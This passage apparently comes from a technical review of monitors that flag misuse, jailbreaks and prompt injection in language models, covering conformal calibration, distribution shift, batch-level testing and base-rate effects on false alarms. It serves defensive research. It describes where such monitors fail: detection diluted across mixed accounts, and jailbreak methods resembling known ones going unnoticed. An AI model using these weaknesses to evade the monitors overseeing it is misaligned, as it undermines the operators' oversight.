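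A 2% gap matters more when the scores normally vary less. If a layer's squared score has a standard deviation of 8% across benign prompts, the gap is a quarter of that. In a model with 32 independent layer scores, a shift of this size in every score would raise the false alarm rate from 10% to about 15%, close to what Min and colleagues observed. Real layer scores are correlated, which would probably make the effect smaller.

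This explanation is an inference, and one result suggests it is incomplete. With 80 calibration prompts the gap should be about 5%, yet the prompt injection tests had about the same average false alarm rate as the backdoor tests. A difference between calibration and test prompts may have contributed in other tests, since Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions does not transfer to emails or coding questions. It cannot explain the excess in the prompt injection tests, which drew both sets of prompts from the same pool. Repeating the leave-one-out step with every statistic refitted would show how much of the excess refitting removes.

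### When live traffic differs from the calibration set

A threshold that is accurate for one collection of harmless prompts can be far off for another. A linear probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions. It blocked 1.8% of 400 prompts from the collection used to set the threshold, and sampling error could account for much of the difference. But it blocked 15% of a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, and 26% of a jailbreak benchmark's benign prompts. The benchmark's developers wrote its benign prompts as counterparts to its harmful ones, so they resemble misuse much more than general instructions do.

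Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found similar errors in probes trained on seven models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training collections, but they flagged between 5% and 21% of a second collection of ordinary instructions as malicious. They also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

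These monitors were probes, but the earlier results on unfamiliar harmless text and Swahili conversations suggest that distance scores have the same weakness. Exchangeability is a condition on the prompts, and no choice of score or calibration formula can compensate when the prompts violate it.

A small difference between calibration and live benign prompts can raise the false alarm rate only by a limited amount. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Bista and colleagues note that the false alarm rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target rate. If 5% of live benign prompts are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, a 1% rate can rise to about 6%. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one source, Enron, and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the rate was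 2.1% against a 1% target.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate on recent live traffic and recalibrate whenever the traffic or the model changes. Bista and colleagues advise designers to finalize the new scorer before collecting fresh legitimate examples and computing new ranks. A designer can also set a separate threshold for each kind of prompt, such as each language, which gives each kind its own guarantee but multiplies the data needed. With a 1% target and 10,000 examples for each of 20 kinds of prompt, this would require 200,000 examples.

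Live traffic contains some misuse, but this usually has little effect on the threshold. Suppose 0.5% of the calibration prompts are harmful and all of them have very high scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the set then flags only about 0.5% of benign prompts, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms than intended but misses some misuse it could have caught. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the effect is negligible.

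Removing suspicious prompts from the calibration set can cause the opposite error. Suppose the designer recalibrates the same score using only prompts that the old monitor did not flag at a 1% false alarm rate. The calibration set is then missing the highest-scoring 1% of benign prompts, so a new threshold set for a 1% rate flags about 2% of benign traffic. Repeating this at every update would raise the rate by almost another percentage point each time. The designer can avoid the problem by having people review a random sample of traffic that includes flagged prompts.

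### Testing batches of prompts

Several prompts together can reveal misuse that none of them reveals alone. Suppose harmful prompts score one standard deviation above benign ones on average, and the scores are Gaussian and independent. At a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor that judges each prompt separately catches 9% of harmful prompts. If an attacker sends ten harmful prompts from one account and the monitor averages their scores, it catches the account 80% of the time and falsely flags 1% of benign accounts.

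Prompts from one user tend to be alike, which reduces this gain. If scores from the same account have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the detection rate falls from 80% to 33%. The designer must also calibrate on whole accounts, so the sample size is the number of benign accounts, not prompts.

Mixing accounts dilutes the signal much more. If 1% of the prompts in a batch are harmful, the batch needs 100,000 prompts to reach the same 80% detection rate. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it needs a billion.

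*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses this dilution with a two-sample test, which checks whether a batch of hidden states comes from the same distribution as an attack-free reference set. Instead of taking a simple average, the test searches adaptively for the features that distinguish the batch. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also separated elaborately framed jailbreaks from direct ones. Like a one-class distance, the test needs no attack examples, so it could suit the same designers.

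In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply Mahalanobis distances and conformal p-values to batches of prompts, but to detect new attack methods rather than to separate attacks from normal use. They assume that every prompt in a stream is an attack. They reduce the hidden states to at most 32 dimensions and fit a mean and a Ledoit–Wolf covariance to each known method. For each method, they compute a prompt's distance and convert it to a p-value by ranking it among the distances of held-out examples. They then average −log p over the last ten prompts and raise an alarm if this average stays high for every known method over three consecutive steps.

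In Qian and colleagues' main test, each stream contained 1,000 prompts. The detector raised no alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method, and it detected 46% of switches to an unknown one. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Methods that resembled a known one were much harder to detect. When Qian and colleagues added the ten-prompt detector to two existing jailbreak filters, the share of otherwise successful attacks intercepted rose from 40% to 47% with one filter and from 30% to 37% with the other. These interception figures assume that escalating a prompt for stricter review prevents the harm.

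The detector shows that Mahalanobis distances on hidden states can keep false alarms rare without a Gaussian threshold, at least in 32 dimensions. A misuse monitor would have to use known kinds of benign traffic in place of the known attack methods, and Qian and colleagues did not test that substitution.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor detects 80 of the harmful ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, the 999,900 benign prompts cause 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.8% of all alarms are correct. At a 5% rate, they cause 49,995 false alarms, and only 0.16% of all alarms are correct.

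For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 80 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.008%. A conformal threshold at that rate requires at least 12,499 calibration prompts to raise any alarm, and about 1.25 million to reduce the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate to a tenth of the target. The monitor would also have to keep its 80% detection rate at this much higher threshold, and no distance-based monitor described here has been shown to do that.

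The share of alarms that are real depends as much on how common misuse is as on the monitor. In Bista and colleagues' simulation of an inbox where 2% of emails are malicious, the BERT classifier with a conformal threshold caught 99.5% of the malicious emails and raised 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, so 78% of its alarms were real. If only one email in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real at the same detection and false alarm rates.

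Distance-based alarms are therefore better suited to selecting prompts for a second check than to blocking users. In the example with a 1% false alarm rate, 10,079 prompts would go to the second stage. If that stage detects 90% of the misuse among these prompts and has a 1% false alarm rate on the benign ones, it raises 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 42% of its alarms are real. This assumes that benign prompts flagged by the first stage are no harder for the second than other benign prompts. If both stages react to the same unusual features, a smaller share of the alarms will be real, so the designer should calibrate the second stage on benign prompts that the first has flagged.
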